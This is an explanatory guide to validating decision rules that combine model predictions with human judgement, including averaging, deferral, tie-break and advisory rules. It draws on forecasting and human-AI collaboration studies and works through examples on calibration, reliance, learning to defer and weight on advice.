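# How to test rules that combine model predictions with human judgement before they are used

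## What these rules are and what validating them means

Many organisations make decisions using both the output of a statistical or machine-learning model and the judgement of a person who knows the work. A combination rule is a fixed, simple procedure that turns the two into one decision. For example, a retailer may average its software's sales forecast with the product manager's, or a bank may use its model to decide the clear loan applications and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer. Every such rule rests on an assumption about how people judge. Validating the rule means gathering evidence, before anyone depends on it, on whether that assumption holds and whether the decisions get better.

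### Half model, half manager

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, proposed a simple rule that gives the model and the manager equal weight. If the model forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the manager forecasts 1,400, the firm plans for 1,200. Blattberg and Hoch compared a simple database model, the managers, and a combination of the two in five business forecasting situations. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. The combination had the highest R² in all five situations, on average 0.09, or 16%, above the better of the two inputs alone.

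Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, notes that managers and models were about equally accurate in these data, and that the managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variance that the models left over. If a model accounts for 60% of the variance, it leaves 40%, and a quarter of that is 10 percentage points, close to the gain that Blattberg and Hoch found. The gain must have come from the managers' private information, which is anything with predictive value that a person knows and the model does not use. The standard illustration is the psychologist Paul Meehl's broken leg. A model may give a man an 80% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will put the chance near zero. Feddersen points out that the cue has to be missing from the model, because a person who corrects for something the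 model already includes counts it twice.

Equal weighting therefore suits a manager who forecasts without first seeing the model's number, is about as accurate as the model, and makes different errors. Averaging helps most when the outcome falls between the two forecasts, which forecasters call bracketing. If sales in the example come to 1,150, the model is off by 150, the manager by 250 and the average by only 50. If sales come to 1,600, above both forecasts, the average is off by 400 and the manager by 200.

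Franses and Legerstee (2011), in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts*, retested the advice on monthly product-level sales at a Netherlands-based pharmaceutical firm, with about fifty experts in 37 countries. For each country and each of twelve forecast horizons, they tried 21 weights, from all expert to all model, and kept the one with the smallest error. The best weight averaged about 0.50, which supports equal weighting as a default when the firm knows nothing about the expert. But the best weight varied a great deal between experts, and actual sales fell between the two forecasts in only about 27% of cases at the shorter horizons. In the paper's 2009 manuscript, some mixture beat both pure forecasts in 89% of the 444 combinations of country and horizon. This is weaker evidence for mixing than it appears, because Franses and Legerstee picked each weight in hindsight,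 using the same data they used to measure the error, and the best of 21 weights chosen that way will seldom be exactly 0 or 1.

A harder test of averaging came from companies whose planners did not forecast independently. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, collected more than 12,000 adjusted forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The planners saw the software's forecast S before settling on a final forecast F, so the average of the two is S + ½(F − S), which halves every adjustment. On retailer data held back for testing, halving the upward adjustments reduced the mean percentage error from 47.7% to 38.5%, although the software alone did better still, at 30.3%. Halving the downward adjustments raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%. About half of the retailer's upward adjustments had gone in the wrong direction, compared with a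 fifth of the downward ones, so halving improved the upward adjustments but discarded useful information from the downward ones. Fildes and colleagues also found that the retailer's planners often confused the sales they expected with the stock they wanted to hold, and there is little reason to average two forecasts when one of them is really an order quantity.

### Four families of rule

Blattberg and Hoch's advice is a form of fixed-weight averaging, which applies the same weights to every case. The weights are chosen in advance and need not be equal.

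In practice, it is far more common for the model to advise a person, who sees its output, may accept or change it, and makes the final decision. Demand planning usually works this way, and the results depend on how planners change the forecasts. In three of the companies that Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

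Under a deferral rule, the model decides the cases where its confidence is high and a person decides the rest. The rule uses the model score, which is the probability or other number the model gives for a case. A bank might approve every loan application with a predicted default risk below 0.10, refuse every one above 0.90 and send the rest to a loan officer. If 700 of 1,000 applications are approved or refused this way, the officer reads the other 300. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) describes this as a logic of delegation, since only one of the two parties makes the final judgement in each case.

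The remaining family of rules keeps the person's and the model's judgements separate, then compares them. In a tie-break rule, which the literature calls the hybrid confirmation tree, the person and the model judge independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. If a clinic reads 1,000 scans this way and the doctor and model agree on 880, it needs 120 second readings. When the doctor and model make the same mistake, nobody catches it. Stored decisions can show how often the second reader prevents a mistake.

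The families of rules can treat the same scan differently. Suppose the model's score is 0.62, the radiologist's own estimate is 0.30, and anything above 0.5 counts as disease. Equal-weight averaging gives 0.46, so no disease. A deferral rule with the bank's cut-offs sends the scan to the radiologist, who also finds no disease. The tie-break rule calls in a colleague. With the model as adviser, the two numbers aren't enough to determine the answer, because it depends on how far the radiologist's estimate moves after seeing the model's score.

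### Calibration, base rates and reliance

All of these procedures take the model score at face value to some degree, which is reasonable only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of cases scored 0.8, about 80% should turn out positive. If only 60 of 100 patients with that score have the disease, the average comes out too high and a deferral rule decides cases that it should refer to a person. Validators measure calibration by comparing scores with outcomes, group by group.

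The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present or the event occurs, so it is 5% if 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease. A change in the base rate can reverse the ranking of two rules. Campagner and colleagues consider two simple rules that are related to the tie-break rule but need no second person. One reports disease only if both doctor and model find it, and the other reports disease if either does. Suppose that doctor and model each detect 80% of the diseased and clear 90% of the healthy, and that their errors are independent within each group. The share of correct decisions is then as follows.

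| Rule | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone, or model alone | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| Disease only if both find it | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| Disease if either finds it | 81.8% | 88.5% |

A hospital that chose among these rules by testing them on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would have picked the worst of the three for screening. The 97.3% overall accuracy can also mislead. Requiring both to agree misses 36% of the patients who have the disease, but there are so few of them that this barely lowers the overall figure.

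Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases, the model alone would get 800 right and the person alone would get 750 right. Both are right in 620 cases and both are wrong in 70, so only the person is right in 130 and only the model is right in 180. The person then follows the model in 60 of the 130, which is over-reliance, and rejects it in 90 of the 180, which is under-reliance. The final decisions are right in 780 cases: the 620 where both were right, the remaining 70 of the 130, and the remaining 90 of the 180. That is 30 more than the person would get right alone and 20 fewer than the model would.

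### Two questions that a validation can answer

Validating a rule can mean showing that it describes what people do, by predicting a person's final decision from a model score and that person's first opinion. It can also mean showing that using the rule leads to better decisions. Decision research has long distinguished the two. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive views of decision-making, which concern how people decide, from normative views, which concern optimal decisions, and prescriptive views, which concern how to help real people decide better. According to the paper, designers are often unaware of which view they have assumed.

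Equal weighting can be useful advice even when it poorly describes what experts do. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) reports that pharmaceutical experts gave too much weight to their own contribution, and that their forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse. Assuming an even split would have given a wrong prediction of their behaviour, yet an even split is close to the average of the best weights in Franses and Legerstee's retest. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* explains why averaging can help although experts are biased. It first divides an expert's forecast into a part that an equation can predict and a remainder of unobserved intuition, which would contain any private information.

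*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that shows the reverse case. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI prediction. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. A rule that predicted every assisted answer without error would describe the participants' judgements perfectly, but if it were used to classify the reviews, it would be right only 69% of the time, four percentage points less than the AI alone.

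The descriptive question matters more for some families of rules than for others. Where the model is an adviser, people's reactions are part of the mechanism, so an organisation cannot forecast the rule's accuracy without knowing them. An averaging rule combines the inputs by arithmetic, so it does not require an account of how people combine them, but it still relies on people judging as they did before. Fildes and colleagues warn that planners who know that a formula will correct their forecasts may put in less effort, or may exaggerate to offset the correction. For example, a manager who wants 1,400 units, and knows that the firm will average the figure with the model's 1,000, can get them by submitting 1,800.

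### What the experiments show on average

The claim that a rule gives better decisions also needs a comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" for cases where the person and model together outperform the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where they outperform both the person alone and the model alone. Their meta-analysis appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024). They kept 74 papers from 5,126 search results, all of which reported the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The papers were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

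Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average performances in units of their standard deviation. The combination did better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because picking the better of two measured performances after the fact favours whichever was lucky. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole deficit, because much of it follows a clear pattern. The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone outperformed the human alone, but beat both by 0.46 when the human was better.

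The study that supplied the hotel reviews shows this contrast within a single design. It also had people classify pictures of birds, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. On that task, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. However, part of the pattern may not depend on psychology. When the model is much more accurate than the person, there are few cases that only the person gets right, and many in which a person who insists on their own answer can overrule a correct one.

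In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the average of −0.23 applies mainly to AI used as an adviser. It is weak evidence about averaging, deferral or tie-breaks. Only three experiments divided sub-tasks between human and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps or harms. The effect also depended on the type of task, averaging −0.27 for choosing among fixed options and 0.19 for creating open-ended content, though the second figure was not distinguishable from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on average. An organisation should not take −0.23 as a forecast for its own rule, because effects varied greatly between experiments and Vaccaro and colleagues could account for only part of the variation.

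Two papers from 2026 try to explain the shortfall. Turchi and colleagues call it the synergy gap, and argue from workshop discussions and existing research that better explanations and interfaces address only part of it. Their paper maps design choices and does not offer a new pooled estimate. Campagner and colleagues derive conditions for synergy from counts like those in the 1,000-case example. If the final decision always follows the person and model when they agree, the combination beats the model only if rescues, where the person correctly overrules the model, outnumber spoils, where the person wrongly overrules it. The example had 70 rescues and 90 spoils, so the combination got 20 fewer cases right than the model. To beat the person as well, the model must correct more of the person's errors than it introduces. In the example, it corrected 90 and introduced 60.

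The condition is little more than arithmetic, but it identifies four counts that a validator needs to collect and that overall accuracy figures for the person and the model do not provide. From seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also report what they call a dominance trap, in which people become less willing to correct an algorithm when it has a strong advantage. This is consistent with the meta-analysis, which found losses where the AI was ahead. It also means that a rule validated with one model may stop working when a better model replaces that one.

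### The order of the work

Validation starts with cheap checks and moves to more expensive ones. The validator writes down the rule and its assumptions, tests whether the assumptions match how people decide, and checks the calibration of the model, the person and the combination. The validator then runs a replay, which applies the rule to stored human and model judgements to compute how well it would have performed. Experiments with decision-makers follow, then a silent run, in which the model works on live cases but they do not see its output. The last test, if the stakes justify the expense, is a randomised trial in the workplace. The organisation uses the results to decide whether to deploy the rule and when to test it again.

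## Writing down the rule and the assumptions inside it

The validator first writes the rule as a procedure that two people would carry out in the same way, and adds a prediction that data could show to be false. No result can contradict a manager who says only that "the model handles the easy cases and staff handle the rest", because if accuracy falls, the manager can reply that the cases the model got wrong were never easy.

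### From a loose rule to one that can fail

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, describe a rule by three choices: whether to ask a person about a case (r), what that person sees (φ), and how the two judgements become one decision (g). For a case with true answer y, the model gives y_M. If r = 0, the model's answer stands. If r = 1, a person sees the display φ and answers y_H, and the final answer is g(y_M, y_H). With ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer and c for the cost of the person's time, the loss on each case is:

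(1 − r) · ℓ(y_M, y) + r · [ℓ(g(y_M, y_H), y) + c]

The formula does not include φ, so it is easy to forget when writing down r and g. But φ matters because y_H can change with what the person sees. According to Gao and colleagues, many theoretical models of human-AI collaboration ignore this effect.

Choosing r usually means choosing one or two thresholds. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) wrote a deferral rule for deciding whether wildlife photographs contain an animal. The rule sends a photograph to a person if the model score lies between θ₁ and θ₂. They tried every pair of thresholds on a grid and kept the most accurate pair that deferred no more than a fixed share of the images. On stored labels, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to follow would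 have reached 99.4%, so no choice of thresholds could have added more than 2.2 percentage points to the model's accuracy. A validator can compute this upper limit in an afternoon, before anyone builds the rule.

The written rule should also include the cap on deferrals, because training may not keep the share of deferred cases reasonable. In one comparison in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), which used five other models as the "experts", one method ended up deferring every case.

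Whether people record their own judgement before or after seeing the model's prediction determines what the validator can learn later. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would break the terms of release, then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of predictions. It was strictly more accurate in 36%, and in about a third of those the person did worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate. These cases could be counted only because people gave their own estimate first. But asking for a first estimate changes the procedure, so a firm that plans to show the algorithm's estimate immediately also needs to test the rule that way.

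A clinic's full rule might read as follows. Version 3 of the model scores every scan. The software reports no disease if the score is below 0.10 and disease if it is above 0.90. A radiologist reads the other scans without seeing the score, and that reading is final. The clinic expects the radiologist to be right on 80% of these scans, judged against a year of follow-up. It will abandon the rule if the radiologist is right on less than 75% of the first 500. If the true rate were 80%, a result that low would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 samples of this size.

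### What each family takes for granted

The prediction of 80% depends on assumptions about the radiologist, and other families of rules depend on different ones. The table lists the main assumptions, the rules that rely on them most, and an observation that would test each assumption.

| Assumption | Rules most exposed | Observation that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Person and model make independent errors | Tie-break, averaging | How often the person is wrong where the model is wrong, compared with where it is right, separately for positive and negative cases |
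| Human skill does not vary with the case | Deferral | People's accuracy on the cases that the rule would send them |
| The model leaves effort unchanged | All | Accuracy and time per case before and after the model arrives |
| People respond to advice in a stable way | Model as adviser | Weight on advice across displays, months and model versions |
| The person has useful private information | Averaging, model as adviser | Whether the person's judgement predicts outcomes among cases with nearly the same model score |
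| People report what they believe | Averaging | Judgements before and after people learn how the firm will combine them |
| The case mix stays the same | Deferral, tie-break | Base rate and spread of scores among the cases that reach people, month by month |

The validator can test for independence using only stored judgements. In the earlier 1,000-case reliance example, the model was wrong on 200 cases, the person on 250 and both on 70. If their errors were independent, they would overlap on about 50 cases, which is 20% of 250. The extra 20 matter because a tie-break rule cannot catch mistakes that the model and the person share. This extra overlap can arise because sick patients are harder than healthy ones for both the model and the person to judge, so the validator repeats the count within each group.

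Testing whether the person has private information also requires comparing outcomes among cases with similar scores. Suppose 200 cases have scores between 0.45 and 0.55, and the person calls 90 of them positive and 110 negative. If 60 of the 90 turn out positive (67%) and 40 of the 110 do (36%), the person knows something that the score does not contain. If the two percentages are equal, asking the person about such cases does not improve the rule.

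A deferral rule can also waste information that only the person or only the model has. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the model each have one of two clues and are each right half the time. Any rule that picks either the person's or the model's prediction is therefore right half the time, although a predictor with both clues would do better.

People can respond differently to advice even when the algorithm stays the same. In a later experiment with 1,096 participants, Noti and Chen showed one group the algorithm's estimate every time a participant had made a first estimate, and showed it to another group only on randomly chosen cases. The first group accepted 31% of the advice they saw, and the second accepted 68%. A firm that measured acceptance while showing the score on every case could therefore badly underestimate how often people would accept it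 if it were shown on only some.

Changes in honesty and effort are harder to detect. If a firm announces that it will average planners' forecasts with the model's, a planner who exaggerates to offset the averaging will submit forecasts further from the model's than before. The validator therefore needs forecasts from before the announcement for comparison. People may also put in less effort because they can see the model's scores. A drop in time per case is a warning sign, though quicker work is not always worse.

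### When the combination cannot beat the better party

Some rules cannot succeed whatever people do, and a validator can exclude them on paper. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into regimes, meaning groups within which the algorithm's expected loss is constant and so is the person's. Regime i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases. The algorithm's loss there is aᵢ and the unaided person's is hᵢ, with averages A and H over all cases. The combination then has the loss:

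c(aᵢ, hᵢ) = (1 − wᵢ) · aᵢ + wᵢ · hᵢ

Here wᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person in regime i. Donahue and colleagues prove that any combination has this form, assuming that its loss in each regime depends only on aᵢ and hᵢ and lies between them.

Under these assumptions, the combination cannot have a lower average loss than the better party if any of the following is true:

- The person's loss is the same in every regime, and so is the algorithm's.
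- One party is at least as good as the other in every regime.
- The weight on the person is the same in every regime.
- The combined loss is a convex function of the two losses, of which a constant weight is a special case.

If the weight w is constant, the average loss is (1 − w)A + wH, which lies between A and H.

This seems to contradict Blattberg and Hoch, whose constant half-and-half mix beat both the model and the manager. But the impossibility results assume that the combined loss lies between the two individual losses. Averaging two numbers can violate that assumption, as it did in the earlier sales example when the outcome fell between the two forecasts. The results therefore apply most directly to decisions such as approve or refuse, where the final answer on each case has to be the person's or the model's.

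If the algorithm is the better party on average, the combination beats both exactly when:

(H − A) · E[w] < Cov(w, δa − δh)

Here δa = aᵢ − A and δh = hᵢ − H are each party's deviations from its average. The left side is the accuracy lost by giving weight to the less accurate party. The covariance on the right is large when the rule relies on the person in the regimes where the algorithm is unusually weak compared with the person.

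Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which doctors misjudge the severity of a disease by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm misjudges it by 0.50. The example has two equally common types of patient. Each cell below gives the value for type 1, then type 2.

| Situation | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Weight on doctor | Combined average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on the weaker party | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 |
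| More weight on the stronger party | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The same weights, larger differences | 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the last row, the left side of the condition is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the covariance is 0.175, so the combination improves on the algorithm's 0.50 by the difference, 0.05. With the smaller differences in the row above, the covariance is only 0.10, and the combination does worse than the algorithm even though the weights favour the right party for both types of patient.

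The gap in performance between the doctor and the algorithm has to vary across types, but the doctor does not have to be good at what the algorithm is bad at. In another of their examples, both do worse on type 1, and the combination still averages 0.45.

If the combination beats both the person and the algorithm overall, it does no better than the person alone in at least one regime. If it did better than the person in every regime, the algorithm would also have to be better than the person in every regime, and then the combination could not beat the algorithm. In the last row of the table, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. The written rule should therefore name the groups for which the validator will report results separately.

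### A deferral forecast that goes wrong

In a deferral rule, the person's judgement has a weight of 0 on the cases the model decides and 1 on the cases it defers. Suppose the model has high confidence scores on 700 of 1,000 cases, decides those, and gets 665 right. People working alone get 880 of the 1,000 right, or 88%. A planner who assumes they will also get 88% of the 300 deferred cases right adds 264 to 665 and predicts 929 correct decisions.

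The cases where the model has low confidence may well be hard for people too. If people get 72% of those 300 cases right, they add 216 correct answers, for a total of 881. The rule then gets only one more case right than people alone, instead of the expected 49.

If people are right on 880 cases overall and on 216 of the 300 deferred to them, they must be right on 664 of the 700 that the model keeps. The model gets 665 of those right. People decide the deferred cases either way, so the rule beats people alone only if the model does better than they do on the cases it keeps. With the overall figure fixed at 880, the rule ties with people alone when they get 215 of the deferred cases right, just under 72%. That is the figure to write down as the result that would refute the claim that the rule beats people alone. For the rule to beat the model alone, people must get more of the 300 deferred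 cases right than the model would.

A sample of 300 deferred cases would estimate the 72% only to within about five percentage points either way, or 15 cases, which is too imprecise to distinguish 881 from 880. The clinic might still want the rule because it saves 700 readings. The validator would then have to test whether accuracy stays about the same while people do less work, and state in advance how large a loss of accuracy the clinic would accept.

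### Simulated experts

Research on deferral has tended to simulate figures like the 72%. Much of this research concerns learning to defer, in which a training procedure learns from data when to pass a case on. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard objective, which adds up the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the rest. The best possible rule passes a case on when the person's chance of being right about it is at least as high as the chance that the most likely answer is correct. Estimating the person's chance for each case requires many human answers. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, objected that the method needs human predictions for every case, which organisations often cannot supply, and ignores limits on staff capacity.

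Researchers have filled the gap with simulated experts. Mozannar and Sontag's early and influential *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and an artificial expert who is perfect on some categories and guesses on the others. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) repeats a published criticism that such experts' errors depend on a single feature or on none, whereas human errors probably depend on how difficult the case is. Another approach is to train a second model, with some extra data, to simulate the expert. *FiFAR* (2023), which presents a fraud-detection dataset, rejects this approach because two models of the same type tend to share the same biases and may agree far too often.

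Artificial experts remain common. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) uses two or three, each with a distinct area of expertise, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses ten with overlapping skills. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes three whose areas of expertise drift over time. These are reasonable ways to check that an algorithm works as designed, but they provide little evidence about whether a rule will work in a clinic, because an expert with a sharply defined speciality gives the algorithm a pattern that real staff may not have.

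Real labels are better, but much depends on how researchers use them. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) includes some images with 30 annotators each. It treats the majority vote as the truth and one randomly drawn annotator as the expert. The errors are human, but the "expert" may be a different person for each image, and that person's vote is also counted in the majority vote.

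Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. The radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI 92.0% and the assisted radiologists 92.3%. Standard deferral, which chooses between the AI and the radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. On two larger datasets, where they simulated the AI's errors by condition, standard deferral beat both the AI and the humans, by 4.0 points on one and 1.3 on the other. Sun and colleagues suspect overfitting on the real dataset because it was small. The simulated errors may also have been easier to learn.

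A version that could also send a case to a radiologist with AI assistance reached 97.5% on the real readings, even when its only input was the condition in question. This suggests that a simple list of the best option for each condition would provide most of the benefit. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one composite reader, so the figure does not describe what any individual radiologist would achieve.

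Mou and colleagues' work on drift is unusual in checking its simulator against real answers. They found nine annotators of CIFAR-10 images who passed the attention checks but became less accurate by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. For three annotators, they built simulated experts that followed the real accuracy curves, and trained a deferral rule that accounts for the drift. It beat the ordinary rule by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points in simulation. When they replayed each annotator's 200 real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from zero. The simulated gains were close to the real ones even though the simulator ignored the difficulty of each image, but results from three people labelling photographs are weak evidence that the same simplification would work for radiologists.

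### What deferral does to the person

Even real stored answers usually come from people who did not know that a model had passed them the case. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing this matters by asking 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions. When the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong, one group saw it anyway and the other saw the message "the model defers to you".

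On these decisions, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the predictions, and 55% when they saw the message. The drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance. The change in the type of error was clearer. The share of needed treatments that clinicians failed to give rose from 31% to 42%, while unnecessary treatments stayed at about 40%. Clinicians may have read the message as a hint that the condition was absent. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change.

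If people's accuracy on the deferred cases fell by seven points in the worked example, they would get 65% of them right, or 195. The total correct would be 860, 20 fewer than with people alone.

The direction of the effect is hard to guess. Bondi and colleagues found that people judged deferred wildlife photographs more accurately when a message told them that the model had deferred but did not reveal its prediction. In that study, people answered one question about each photograph, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and not for others. The exact wording and layout of the message therefore belong in the written rule, under φ.

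Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three deferral algorithms to chest X-rays, with a rare class that made up 3.2% of the training images. When the algorithms deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare class. If new images had the same mix as the training images, the rare class would make up between 12% and 16% of what people see, so deferral would make the mix more even. When the researchers made one class scarce in training on photographs of galaxies, about 90% of the images that two of the algorithms deferred came from that class, which made the mix less even.

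Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. People who saw equal numbers of each type correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies. This figure was 62% for people who saw 90% smooth galaxies and 79% for those who saw 10%. An exploratory analysis suggests that participants expected a more even split and doubted themselves after a run of identical answers. They were not experts and received no feedback, so trained staff may react differently. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test whether a warning restores accuracy.

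## Testing whether the rule describes how people decide

A firm that shows its planners a model's forecast needs to know what they will do with it. If the written rule includes a prediction, such as that planners will move their own forecasts halfway towards the model's, the firm can test that prediction on past cases with a few dozen planners, without risk to live decisions.

### Measuring weight on advice

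The planner records a first estimate, J₁. The software then shows the model's estimate, M, and the planner records a final estimate, J₂. Weight on advice is the fraction of the gap that the planner covered:

weight on advice = (J₂ − J₁) / (M − J₁)

Himmelstein (2022) gives the example of a person who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight on the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. The weight would be 0 if the person had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it outright. If w is the weight, J₁ the first estimate, M the advice and J₂ the final estimate, then J₂ = w·M + (1 − w)·J₁. Almost any final estimate can be written in this form, so a weight of 0.38 does not show that the person reached 155 by averaging.

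Most research on reliance follows this sequence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of over-reliance and under-reliance. Twenty used a sequence of steps and four showed the advice from the start, with some doing both. Twenty of the 22 relied on novices, so they provide limited evidence about a firm's experienced staff.

In older studies, the mean weight people placed on advice was commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein, and researchers usually interpret this as a bias towards one's own opinion. A low weight is a mistake only if giving the advice more weight would have improved the judgement, so the validator needs the outcomes as well as the weights.

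The formula can give extreme weights when the person's first estimate is close to the model's. If the person starts at 150 and the model gives 151, the weight is 5 if the person ends at 155 and −2 if they end at 148. Researchers therefore discard cases with small gaps. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, had people estimate risks as percentages and dropped every case in which the gap was under five percentage points. The cut-off makes the average more stable, but it removes the cases where person and model nearly agreed, and agreement may also affect people by making them more confident.

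Values outside 0 to 1 can also occur when the gap is large. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they went past it. Some analysts change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. This protects the average from extreme values, but it makes a planner who reacts against the model look the same as one who ignores it. The validator should count these cases before changing them.

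A less obvious choice is how to average. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played city managers as part of a university course. In each round they forecast a number, such as applications to a grant programme, saw a recommendation and revised their forecast. The recommendation was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had fixed these recommendations in advance, so no live AI was involved. They then summarised the same revisions in two ways.

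| Label on the advice | Pooled weight | Average across participants |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The pooled weight is the single number that best fits all the revisions by least squares. It equals an average of the weights from individual rounds, with each round counted in proportion to the square of its gap. Suppose a person moves 2 in a round with a gap of 10, and 70 in a round with a gap of 100. The weights are 0.2 and 0.7, so their plain average is 0.45. The pooled weight is (10 × 2 + 100 × 70) / (10² + 100²), or about 0.70, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first.

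The order of the three sources reverses between the columns, so someone who reported only one column could conclude that people favoured the AI system or that they favoured the human expert. Neither conclusion would be safe, because the differences between sources were small compared with their uncertainty, and each source appeared on different tasks in a fixed order. Liu and Sinchaisri also tried several cut-offs for small gaps, with and without truncation. None of these choices changed a participant average by more than 0.03, so the treatment of odd values mattered far less here than the method of averaging.

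If everyone had used the same constant weight, the two columns would agree apart from noise. For the city's AI system, the 95% interval around the pooled weight ran from 0.42 to 0.79, just above the participant average of 0.38. This is some evidence against one shared weight, although the 0.38 is also uncertain. The pooled figure is more useful for predicting a firm's total forecast error, since large gaps usually matter most for that, while the participant average better describes a typical planner.

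Either figure can hide differences between cases. Green and Chen's participants estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than the one people gave unaided, and participants were simply shown it, they gave it an average weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. The gap of 0.38 fell to 0.07 when participants first had to record an estimate of their own. A validator would have missed this serious problem by reporting only the overall weight, and would have missed most of it by testing only the version in which participants recorded their own estimate first.

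Seeing the model's predictions can also change people's first estimates on later cases. Green and Chen scored predictions from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. In the loan task, people who never saw the algorithm's predictions scored 0.757, while those who saw them after each first estimate scored 0.799 on their first estimates alone. They seem to have learned something about the task from the algorithm's earlier predictions. After the first few cases, J₁ therefore no longer shows what the person would have said without a model. To measure that, a validator needs a separate group that never sees the model's predictions.

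### Averaging and choosing

Suppose two offices each have ten planners, who all start with an estimate of 100, and the model predicts 200. In the first office, all ten settle on 150. In the second, five stay at 100 and five switch to 200. Both offices have a mean final estimate of 150 and a mean weight of 0.5 on the model, but nobody in the second office used a weight of 0.5. If the true figure is 150, the planners in the first office make no error and those in the second are each off by 50. If it is 200, the average error is 50 in both offices, but in the second, five planners are off by 100 and the other five make no error.

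The second office is closer to what psychologists have found. In 2009, the judgement researchers Soll and Larrick observed that the weights people give to advice typically cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. People often try to pick the better estimate when they could compromise. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) concludes from this that an average weight of 0.39 does not mean that people consistently move 39% of the way towards the advice.

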